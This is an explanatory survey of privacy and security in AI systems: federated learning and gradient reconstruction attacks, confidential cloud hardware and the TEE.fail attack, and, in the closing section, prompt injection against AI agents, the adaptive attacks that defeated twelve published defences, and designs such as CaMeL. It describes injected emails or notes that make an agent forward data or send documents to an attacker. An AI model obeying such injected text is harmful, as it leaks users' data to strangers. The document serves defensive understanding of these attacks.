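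Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, states the values of ε and δ but also says the model's small size helps developers train custom models that are "private by design". That phrase could mislead a hospital that adapts VaultGemma to its own patient records. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that the formal guarantee covers the data used in the original training. The hospital's records would need their own protection during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. VaultGemma's technical report warns about the opposite mistake, in which developers protect only the fine-tuning data and create "a false sense of security" about the rest of the training data.

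*DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still often makes models substantially less useful. One way to reduce this loss is to protect less of the data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training on people's choices between two answers, and its guarantee covers only which answer a person preferred. However small its ε, it does not protect a patient's name in the text of the question.

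## Federated learning: training AI on data that stays on the device

InstaHide was meant to make private images safe to share, while in federated learning the participants do not share their data at all. Researchers at Google proposed the method for phones, which hold text and photos that are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) described leaving the data on the phones and combining "locally-computed updates" into one shared model. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used federated learning for word suggestions in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Other groups have built versions that let hospitals or banks train a joint model without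 pooling their records.

### How the training works

Training happens in rounds.

1. The server chooses a group of phones, usually ones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone runs the model on its own user's data and calculates how the model should change to do better on that data.
3. Each phone sends this change, called an update, back to the server. The data stays on the phone.
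4. The server averages the updates, adjusts the shared model and starts the next round.

Google trained one Japanese keyboard model this way for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round.

The update is usually a gradient, which has one entry for each of the model's many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each entry is the rate at which the model's error would grow if that weight increased slightly. Training reduces the error by lowering weights with positive entries and raising those with negative ones.

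Federated learning usually comes with a promise that users' raw data never leaves the device. In 2017 Google described the method as "keeping all the training data on device" (quoted in Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*). Google and Apple made a similar promise about the contact lists on people's phones. Both promises are about where the data is stored, but a user might reasonably take them to mean that nobody else can find out what the data contains.

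### What one update reveals

Suppose a health app trains a very small model to predict a person's resting heart rate from their age and the number of alcoholic drinks they have each week:

prediction = w₁ × age + w₂ × drinks + b

The current weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = 4. One user is 52, has 14 drinks a week and has a resting heart rate of 80. The model predicts 52 + 28 + 4 = 84, so its error, e, is 4. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient has three entries:

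- for w₁: e × age = 4 × 52 = 208
- for w₂: e × drinks = 4 × 14 = 56
- for b: e = 4

The phone sends only 208, 56 and 4. The last number is the error, so the server can divide the other two by it to get 52 and 14. The server also has the model, so it can recalculate the prediction of 84 and subtract the error to get the heart rate, 80, which completes the user's record. The calculation fails only if the model's prediction was exactly right, because then all three numbers are zero.

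Mixing in other people's data makes this harder. Suppose the update also covers someone aged 60 who has 10 drinks a week and a heart rate of 72, and the model's error for this person is 12. The combined entries are then 928, 176 and 16, and the same division gives an age of 58 and 11 drinks a week, which describes neither person.

This blending does not always protect individual examples in a large neural network. The network contains many units that each resemble the small model, and a common type of unit switches off for some inputs. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, point out that if only one example in a batch leaves a unit on, that unit's part of the update is a scaled copy of the example, which the server can recover by division, as before.

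### Reconstruction from updates

Google's engineers anticipated part of the problem. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, noted that a keyboard model often has weights that change only when the user types a particular word. Anyone who inspected the update could therefore tell which words the user had recently typed, but not their order.

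Three years later Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered whole images and sentences. Their program started with random data and adjusted it until its gradient matched that of the real data. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, and the sentences had only a few mismatched words.

The attack worked on at most eight images at a time, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers had modified the image-recognition network to suit their method. Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack, but cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to about 45%. Setting more than about 20% of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest, also stopped it and seemed to reduce accuracy less. However, the researchers tested this defence only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it.

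### Secure aggregation

Zhu and colleagues considered cryptography the most secure defence. Bonawitz and colleagues had designed one cryptographic method, secure aggregation, in 2016 so that the server could recover only the sum of many phones' updates.

In the health example, the two phones have errors of 4 and 12. They agree on a secret random number, say 57. The first phone adds it to its error and sends 61, while the second subtracts it and sends −45. Neither number reveals a phone's error to the server, but they add up to 16, the correct total. In the full protocol, every pair of phones shares such a secret for every entry in the update, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock so that each masked number looks random. If a phone loses its connection, the others hold pieces of its secrets that let the server remove the leftover masks.

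The designers considered three kinds of server. The first is honest but curious, the second lies about which phones have dropped out, and the third also reads the memory of a limited number of phones. In all three cases, they assumed every phone follows the protocol. They left arbitrarily malicious servers, and servers that collude with users, to a longer paper. They acknowledged that the server passes on the phones' encryption keys and could therefore impersonate the phones. They claimed that the protocol protected users against "anything less than an actively malicious attack by the server".

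### Servers that cheat

In federated learning, the server normally chooses the model that the phones receive. In late 2021 two groups showed how much a malicious server could gain from this control. Boenisch and colleagues altered the model's weights before sending it to users, so that units more often responded to only one example. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) made small changes to the model's structure, or only to its weights if it already had a suitable layer. In both attacks the phones followed the protocol and sent ordinary updates.

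| Work | Server's behaviour | Data behind the update | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Follows the protocol | Up to 8 small images | Near-identical copies |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Follows the protocol | 100 photographs | About 22%, exactly |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Follows the protocol | 100 film reviews | About 25%, exactly |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Alters the model | 100 photographs | 46% to 58%, exactly, depending on the model's size |
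| Boenisch and colleagues | Alters the model | 100 film reviews | 65%, exactly |
| Fowl and colleagues | Alters the model | 64 photographs | Most, almost perfectly |
| Fowl and colleagues | Alters the model | 16,384 photographs | One, exactly |

The last result matters for secure aggregation because Fowl and colleagues recovered the photograph from a sum over thousands of others. They concluded that secure aggregation would then only shuffle the data, so the server could obtain someone's photograph but would not know whose it was unless the picture itself showed that. The photograph they recovered included a legible number plate, which they blanked out before publishing.

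*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a system that combined secure aggregation with noise from every phone. In the experiments, the server filled a round with fake phones it controlled and one real one. It could then subtract the fake phones' known contributions from the sum to isolate the real user's update. That update contained only a small share of the noise meant to protect the group, and the researchers recovered high-quality images and text from it.

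The researchers said that they had not broken the cryptography. The protection depends on enough honest phones taking part in each round, and the server chooses the phones. A server with hundreds of fake phones is plausible, since Google researchers once introduced 189 of them into Gboard's real training system for a study. The attack also wouldn't need the whole company's involvement, because at many firms two or three employees can approve a change to the code.

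This attack is outside the scope of the 2016 protocol, whose designers had excluded malicious servers that control users. But users who are told that their data never leaves the phone do not hear about that exclusion. Boenisch and colleagues called it misleading to market federated learning without further protection as a way of minimising data. In *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of the attacks and defences, Zhao (2024) likewise concluded that the privacy premise of federated learning fails in a wide variety of settings. It may still be literally true that the photograph stays on the phone, since the phone sends only an update, but this does little to protect the user if the server can calculate the photograph from that update.

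### Large batches and added noise

Defenders reasonably reply to many of these results that real systems combine far more data than the experiments did. Fowl and colleagues report that, before the malicious-server attacks, the best method recovered only 28% of the images in a batch of 48, even by a generous measure. Averaging also weakens some of the later attacks. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the updates from 20 batches of 100 handwritten digits, the share they could recover fell from 54% to 2%.

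Averaging helps only if it happens before the server sees the updates, which secure aggregation is designed to ensure. Even then, one photograph out of 16,384 was recovered, so a large group does not protect everyone in it. Each person's risk in such a round is small, but an architectural guarantee should cover everyone. Phones can also train for several steps before sending anything. This made little difference for simple networks but reduced the quality of images recovered from convolutional networks, which are often used for pictures.

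Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result, does not depend on batch size in this way, but it does depend on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, users must trust the server to do so. If each phone adds a small share, users must trust that most of the other phones are real. If each phone adds enough to protect itself, users do not have to trust anyone else, but the model becomes much less accurate. Boenisch and colleagues therefore advised people to take part only if they trusted the server or if their own phone added enough noise, but acknowledged that companies were unlikely to accept the loss of accuracy.

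Google mostly chose to add the noise on the server, where outsiders had no way to check that any was added. By 2024 it had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy, according to Daly and colleagues, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees cover a device's whole contribution, so they do not weaken when a user types the same secret repeatedly, unlike VaultGemma's guarantee, which weakens when text recurs. At the lower end of the ε range, one device can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At the upper end the limit is about 880,000 times, which offers little formal protection.

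### Google's new definition

In the same 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues, all at Google, largely accepted the critics' case. They wrote that a dishonest or compromised provider could infer private details from individual updates, and that defending secure aggregation against fake participants remained an open problem. They added that the label "federated learning" had never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

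They also proposed a new definition of federated learning. The 2019 definition, published by Google researchers and others, required that each participant's raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The 2024 definition drops this requirement and instead has participants keep full control over their data, which programs may use it, and how well those programs anonymise the results. For systems from 2025 onwards, the paper sets a goal of strong protection "against even a malicious service provider", with properties that users or outside auditors can verify.

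This is a better promise in that it addresses what people want to prevent. It also suits Google, because phones cannot train large models and the old definition kept the company from moving the work to its servers. Both motives appear in the paper.

### Gboard in 2026

Google put the new definition into practice with a system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026. Phones running Gboard now encrypt their raw training data and upload it to Google's servers, which do the training. The old promise that the data stays on the device is no longer even literally true of this system.

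Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for two entries. One identifies the software that manages the decryption keys, and the other is a policy containing the exact programs that may process the data. The key software and these programs all run on confidential hardware, and the key software releases keys only to these programs. Anyone can read the published programs to check that they add the required noise before releasing a result. If the hardware works as intended, a malicious operator can no longer skip the noise. Filling a round with fake phones should not help either, because the program adds the full noise no matter how many participants are real.

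Google also got better models for the same privacy, because the server can schedule each phone's data evenly and doesn't have to wait for phones to be available. For the Japanese keyboard model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Google then tested a new English model against the existing one, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed about equally fast with both, but the new model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget.

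Daly and colleagues report that budget on a different scale from ε, as 0.215 compared with 0.641. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 4.7, compared with 8.3. The new bound is much tighter, but it still allows one device to make a result about a hundred times as likely.

The guarantee also depends on new assumptions. Users no longer have to trust Google to add noise but, as with Meta's Private Processing, they must trust the hardware and rely on someone to read the published software. That person must also check how the programs handle settings that Google supplies later and does not publish. The software that manages the decryption keys enforces the time limit on decryption only on a "best-effort" basis. So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to ten million weights, about a hundredth the size of VaultGemma.

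Google had already used the same key-management design in 2025 for a system that uses language models to summarise data from devices and releases only totals with added noise. Not every product described as federated learning has these protections. A hospital that joins a project with plain averaging, for example, sends updates from which a malicious coordinator might be able to reconstruct scans.

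Running a finished model on the phone avoids sending updates at all. This protects the user's data but exposes the model to attackers, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found in *Breaking SafetyCore* with an Android service that detects nudity in images.

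## Cloud AI on confidential hardware

Phones can run only fairly small models, so an assistant that has to reason over many messages or long documents usually sends them to a larger model on a server. The server needs the text in readable form, so in an ordinary cloud service the operator's staff could also read it, or accidentally copy it into a log while investigating a fault. Apple, Meta and Google each offer a service that is supposed to prevent this, even when the company runs the servers.

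Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow to run a modern AI model. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's service by the security firm NCC Group, running such a model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as generating a digital signature. The three companies therefore rely on hardware to protect the readable text.

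### How a server shows what it is running

Meta's service uses the common form of confidential hardware, which works roughly as follows.

1. The server runs the AI software in a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it never reveals, so the software managing the rest of the server cannot read it.
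2. The processor computes a hash of the protected software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key unique to that chip. This is remote attestation. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, so the user's phone can check that a genuine chip made the signature.
3. The phone checks that the measurement appears in a public log of approved software. If it doesn't, the phone sends nothing. Researchers can examine the software behind the log entries for code that would leak data.
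4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can decrypt it.
5. The machine answers and keeps no copy of the request, so someone who breaks in tomorrow cannot read today's messages.

Attestation is the most important protection, because anyone who could forge an attestation could cause the phone to encrypt its request for an ordinary computer, which would make the other protections irrelevant.

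### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers built with its own chips. Apple locks down the whole server instead of protecting one virtual machine from the rest of it. Apple promises that what users send is "never available to Apple", not even to the administrators who run the servers.

To support this, Apple left out tools that data-centre staff normally depend on. The servers have no remote shell where an engineer could type commands, and no general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of audited logs and measurements can leave the servers. A server also discards the encryption key for its storage whenever it restarts, so anything it wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable.

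Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server, who might extract the data it is processing. The first of Apple's two defences against this attacker is to make tampering expensive and easy to notice. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches.

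The second defence is meant to stop attackers from targeting a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the credential that authorises a request does not identify the user. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers, which Apple's system selects without knowing whose phone it is. Someone who compromised one server could therefore read a small share of requests, but would struggle to find a particular person's. The design is sensible, but it supports a weaker promise than "never available".

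Outsiders can check a good deal because Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build, along with some source code and tools for simulating a server on a Mac. It may take up to 90 days to do so after a build enters the log, so phones may send data to software that no outsider has yet read. The log still preserves the evidence, so a malicious build would probably be discovered later, after it had handled people's requests.

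The promise to retain nothing also depends on what Apple uses the servers for. *PCC* (2024), a commentary on the launch by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that Apple can keep the promise if the servers only answer requests, but not if it also uses them to train models on the data.

### Meta and Google

Meta and Google make promises similar to Apple's but allow different checks. The table draws on Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Apple's column describes the original 2024 design.

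| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cannot read the data | Anyone but the user, including Apple | Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else | Anyone but the user, including Google |
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
| Attackers considered | Staff with administrative access, and skilled attackers with physical access | Insiders, suppliers and other users, but not Meta colluding with its hardware makers | Insiders, alone or together, and hackers who exploit software or hardware flaws |
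| What outsiders can examine | Software images and some source code | Software images, for eligible researchers, but not the models or their standing instructions | Hashes of the software, with more access planned |

Google's auditors, Anderson and colleagues, did not accept its headline promise, writing that Google could still expose user data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". A central Google system certifies every server, and Google could make it certify altered software that copied users' data. Google also builds the AI chips, so it could add a hidden means of extracting the data. The auditors regard this power as unavoidable and credit Google with strong protection against rogue employees. They also found that only Google, and auditors it allows into its internal systems, could verify whether anyone had compromised the service.

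Apple has a similar power over its original servers, because it designs the chips and approves the software. Outside researchers can look for a malicious change in the published software, but they would have much more trouble finding one in a chip. Meta avoids this problem by buying its processors from other companies, but its promise can be only as strong as the protection their processors provide.

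### What the auditors found

Meta commissioned two audits before launch, one by Trail of Bits (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*) and one by NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

| Audit | Effort | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, Meta | 12 engineer-weeks | 28: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed |
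| Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta | 115 person-days | 21 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Anderson and colleagues, Google | 100 person-days | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | Google said it was working on fixes |

Two of the high-severity faults at Meta had the same cause. The processor measured the main software but not the configuration files and hardware descriptions that the protected machine also loaded. A malicious insider could have used these to run extra code or read protected memory, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The third fault was that attestations were not tied to a particular connection, so someone who had broken into one machine once could have kept presenting its old attestation from a fake server. Meta fixed all three faults.

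Two other high-severity findings were only partly fixed. Outsiders still could not rebuild Meta's published software from source code, so they could not be certain from reading the source what the servers ran. WhatsApp also accepted an attestation from any suitable AMD chip, whoever owned it, and attestation keys from some compromised AMD chips were already public. A Meta engineer might therefore have used one of those keys to impersonate a protected server.

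Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised chips in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and it considers this sufficient. Hess and colleagues disagreed because the log does not show where a listed chip came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) therefore slightly overstated Meta's fixes when it said the company had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

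The eight unfixed findings were all of low or informational severity. In one, an eavesdropper can estimate the length of an answer from the size of the encrypted traffic. In another, someone could record the traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, a problem Meta says it is working on.

Two of Google's medium-severity findings were about attacks that could overload the service. The third was a privacy risk that an insider might link a request to a user by comparing when different servers handled it. Google replied that this would be difficult because so many people use the service at once.

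None of the audits tested the processors against physical attack. Hess and colleagues did not attempt any tampering, and Anderson and colleagues excluded the AMD platform from their review. In a report completed in August 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs identified the chips, partly because an attacker would need physical access, custom tools and advanced skills.

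### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

By the end of October 2025, academic researchers had published three physical attacks on confidential hardware. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's notice about the attacks, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that on Intel products these two affected SGX, an earlier form of confidential computing, on third-generation Xeon processors.

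TEE.fail extended the problem to DDR5 memory, which current products use. According to SecurityWeek, the attack works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology that Meta and Google use, even with AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding protection. It also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

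Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix carried out the TEE.fail attack with cheap off-the-shelf electronics, SC Media reports. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

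The forum post reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They demonstrated this on test systems belonging to two blockchain projects, not on the AI services. On its own, a valid Intel attestation therefore now shows only that someone signed the report with a genuine chip's key, not that the named software is running or that the hardware is protecting it. The user's phone also needs evidence from another source that nobody has tampered with the chip.

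A list of authorised chips helps here, because a phone that accepts only those chips would reject a key extracted from a machine elsewhere. But the list would not help if the attacker had tampered with a listed chip, and the company that runs the data centre has the best opportunity to do that.

### The chipmakers' exclusion

AMD told the researchers that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. According to the forum post, an update to the processor's internal code cannot repair the memory encryption. The researchers expect software countermeasures to be expensive.

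Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for some customers. A bank that rents servers may mainly fear hackers who take over the cloud company's software remotely, and may trust the company to keep its servers physically secure. Confidential hardware still gives that bank useful protection, since Intel's and AMD's threat models both include an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

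The exclusion of physical attacks does not fit a promise to protect data from the operator. Meta's stated aim, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, was to make user data inaccessible even to people with "physical access to the systems". A company that runs its own data centre always has that access and also controls the operating system, so it already has both things that TEE.fail requires. The security writer Bruce Schneier likewise objected in his post that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

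How much this matters depends on whether the attacker is an employee or the company. An employee acting alone has to get past guards and cameras, tamper with a server unnoticed, and wait for the right person's request to arrive there. The outside relay and anonymous credentials make that wait long. But if Meta itself wanted the data, perhaps under government pressure, its guards would not stop it. It could tamper with many servers, and the main obstacles would be the number of employees who would have to keep quiet and the damage if one of them talked.

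The technology site Wombatech (2025) reported that none of the three chipmakers makes this exclusion prominent, and that many companies using the technology make false or misleading claims about it. Meta's white paper is better, listing physical attacks among the threats and describing several defences. One defence is encrypting memory to prevent inspection, but TEE.fail had extracted secrets from encrypted memory a year before the white paper's latest edition. Meta also acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia GPUs is not encrypted, and relies on the chips' packaging to make it hard to reach.

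A service can add protections that its supplier leaves out. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta document each processor's chain of custody, put tamper-evident seals on servers, and eventually let a third party verify these measures. Third-party verification is essential if the service is meant to protect against Meta itself, because Meta would otherwise be checking its own work.

### Apple on Google's servers

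The three attacks affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, so they revealed no weakness in Apple's own servers. But in 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says its privacy commitments are the same there. Its promise that nobody but the user can access the data therefore now applies to hardware whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, in buildings that another company controls.

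Apple has tried to compensate for this. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, which should prevent someone from substituting a compromised machine from elsewhere. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires the software attestation to rest on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so forging Intel's part alone should not be enough. Apple also keeps the keys in a separate protected machine and still controls which software its devices will trust.

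These measures go well beyond relying on Intel alone. They are probably strongest against an outsider or a single dishonest supplier. Google is harder to guard against because it makes one of the security chips and has physical access to all the others. Apple has not yet published enough detail to show what would happen if Google tampered with a machine already in the ledger. It promised an updated security guide later in 2026 and said the service would get its full protections only gradually during a summer preview.

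### Compatibility with end-to-end encryption

WhatsApp tells its users that only the people in a conversation can read it. Critics doubt that the company can keep this promise while sending messages to a server that reads them, however well the hardware protects that server.

de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, in *AI Assistants*, argue that confidential hardware and end-to-end encryption are "not interchangeable". End-to-end encryption depends on mathematics and on the software at each end. Confidential hardware depends on the design and manufacture of a chip, and researchers keep finding new flaws in such chips. The authors consider it a large improvement over an ordinary server but recommend running AI on the user's device whenever possible. Where that is impossible, they want a system in which no third party could read a message without breaking encryption, a standard that current confidential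 hardware does not meet.

Apple and Meta partly agree. Apple writes that complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" for Private Cloud Compute, though it also describes the phone's connection to its server as end-to-end encrypted. Meta says it aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but acknowledges that the technology requires "different security guarantees".

End-to-end encryption also requires some trust in the provider. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that WhatsApp's source code is not public, so users already have to trust Meta not to put malicious code in the app. But the AI service adds chipmakers, a relay company and a log keeper to the parties that users must trust. It also creates a readable, if short-lived, copy of the messages outside the participants' phones.

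When one member of a group chat asks for a summary, everyone's messages go to the server, including those of members who may not have agreed to this. de Alfaro and colleagues recommend that AI features stay off until users specifically consent. Meta makes its features optional and lets people keep a chat's messages out of them through a setting, but the setting doesn't protect members who don't know about it.

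Web search weakens the promise further. When a user's question needs current information, the model may write a search query based on the conversation and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn the feature off. Meta also limits each query to 100 characters, but that is long enough to contain a name and a diagnosis.

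## AI agents designed to resist prompt injection

Confidential hardware can stop a company's staff from reading a user's messages, but it has no effect on what an AI model does when it reads them. If an email contains a prompt injection, an assistant asked only to summarise the inbox might forward the other emails to a stranger.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, because a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) explains why the same remedy does not work inside a language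 model. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A model with tools can send money or delete files if it follows the wrong instruction.

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions, with partial success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

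A low attack success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Twelve defences that depended on recognising attacks

Many researchers have tried to help the model recognise malicious text, or have added a second model to detect it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

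They argued that the original tests were too easy because they used fixed lists of old attacks or generic search programs with little computing power. In the new tests, the attackers adapted to each defence and had ample computing power. The team used three automated methods, each of which improved its attempts based on earlier results, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

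| How the defence works | Defences | Success of automated attacks after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
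| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON failed in 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of them, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Human attackers were even more successful than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

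The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on tasks similar to those in its original paper. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, in which the user tries to misuse the model. Some attackers received more feedback than a stranger sending an email would normally get, such as a filter's confidence score. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks does not establish that a defence is secure.

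The study did not include CaMeL, a defence of a different kind that five of its authors had helped to develop.

### Limiting what the text can do

CaMeL belongs to a group of designs that assume an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and that restrict what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent, all of which make it less flexible.

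In the simplest design, a customer-service bot chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results of those actions. Text in the results therefore cannot influence it.

In another pattern, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

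A third pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. If the task is to find this month's invoices and forward them to the accounts department, each model's only output is whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file forwarded, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model.

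### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL was an attempt to keep more of that generality. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

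1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes but does not show them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools.
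4. The interpreter attaches labels to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is on a trusted list. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

If an attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to delete the user's files, the instruction has no effect, because the program contains no deletion step and the model that reads the notes cannot delete anything.

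The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker, because it separated the two models but did not track where data came from. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design," the paper that introduced CaMeL, pointed out this flaw, and Willison accepted it. In CaMeL, the attacker's address is not on the trusted list, so the interpreter does not send the document automatically.

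However, the labels cannot show whether the address is really Bob's. If Bob has just changed his address, the interpreter will ask the user about his new one too. In both cases, the document's safety depends on the user checking the address.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

The CaMeL paper answers no in a section titled "So, are prompt injections solved now?" Someone has to write and update the security policies. A policy that trusts too many recipients will let data out, while a strict one will require approval so often that users tire and agree to everything.

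CaMeL's designers also excluded attacks that affect only text, according to Narisetty and colleagues. If a malicious document causes the quarantined model to write a false summary, CaMeL will deliver that summary to the user. It also does not protect users who paste an attacker's text into their own request, because it treats the whole request as trusted.

The third gap is side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error or how long it takes to run. The authors demonstrated two of these against their own system and wrote that it "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

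*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways CaMeL can leak secrets. If a secret causes a program to change a value, CaMeL labels the new value as secret. But if the secret causes the program to leave the value alone, the label stays public, even though the unchanged value may reveal the secret. Computer scientists have known about this type of leak since the 1970s. The paper also finds that CaMeL can reveal a little more each time it retries a failed program, because whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on the secret.

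CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and the CaMeL paper calls formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs. On simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

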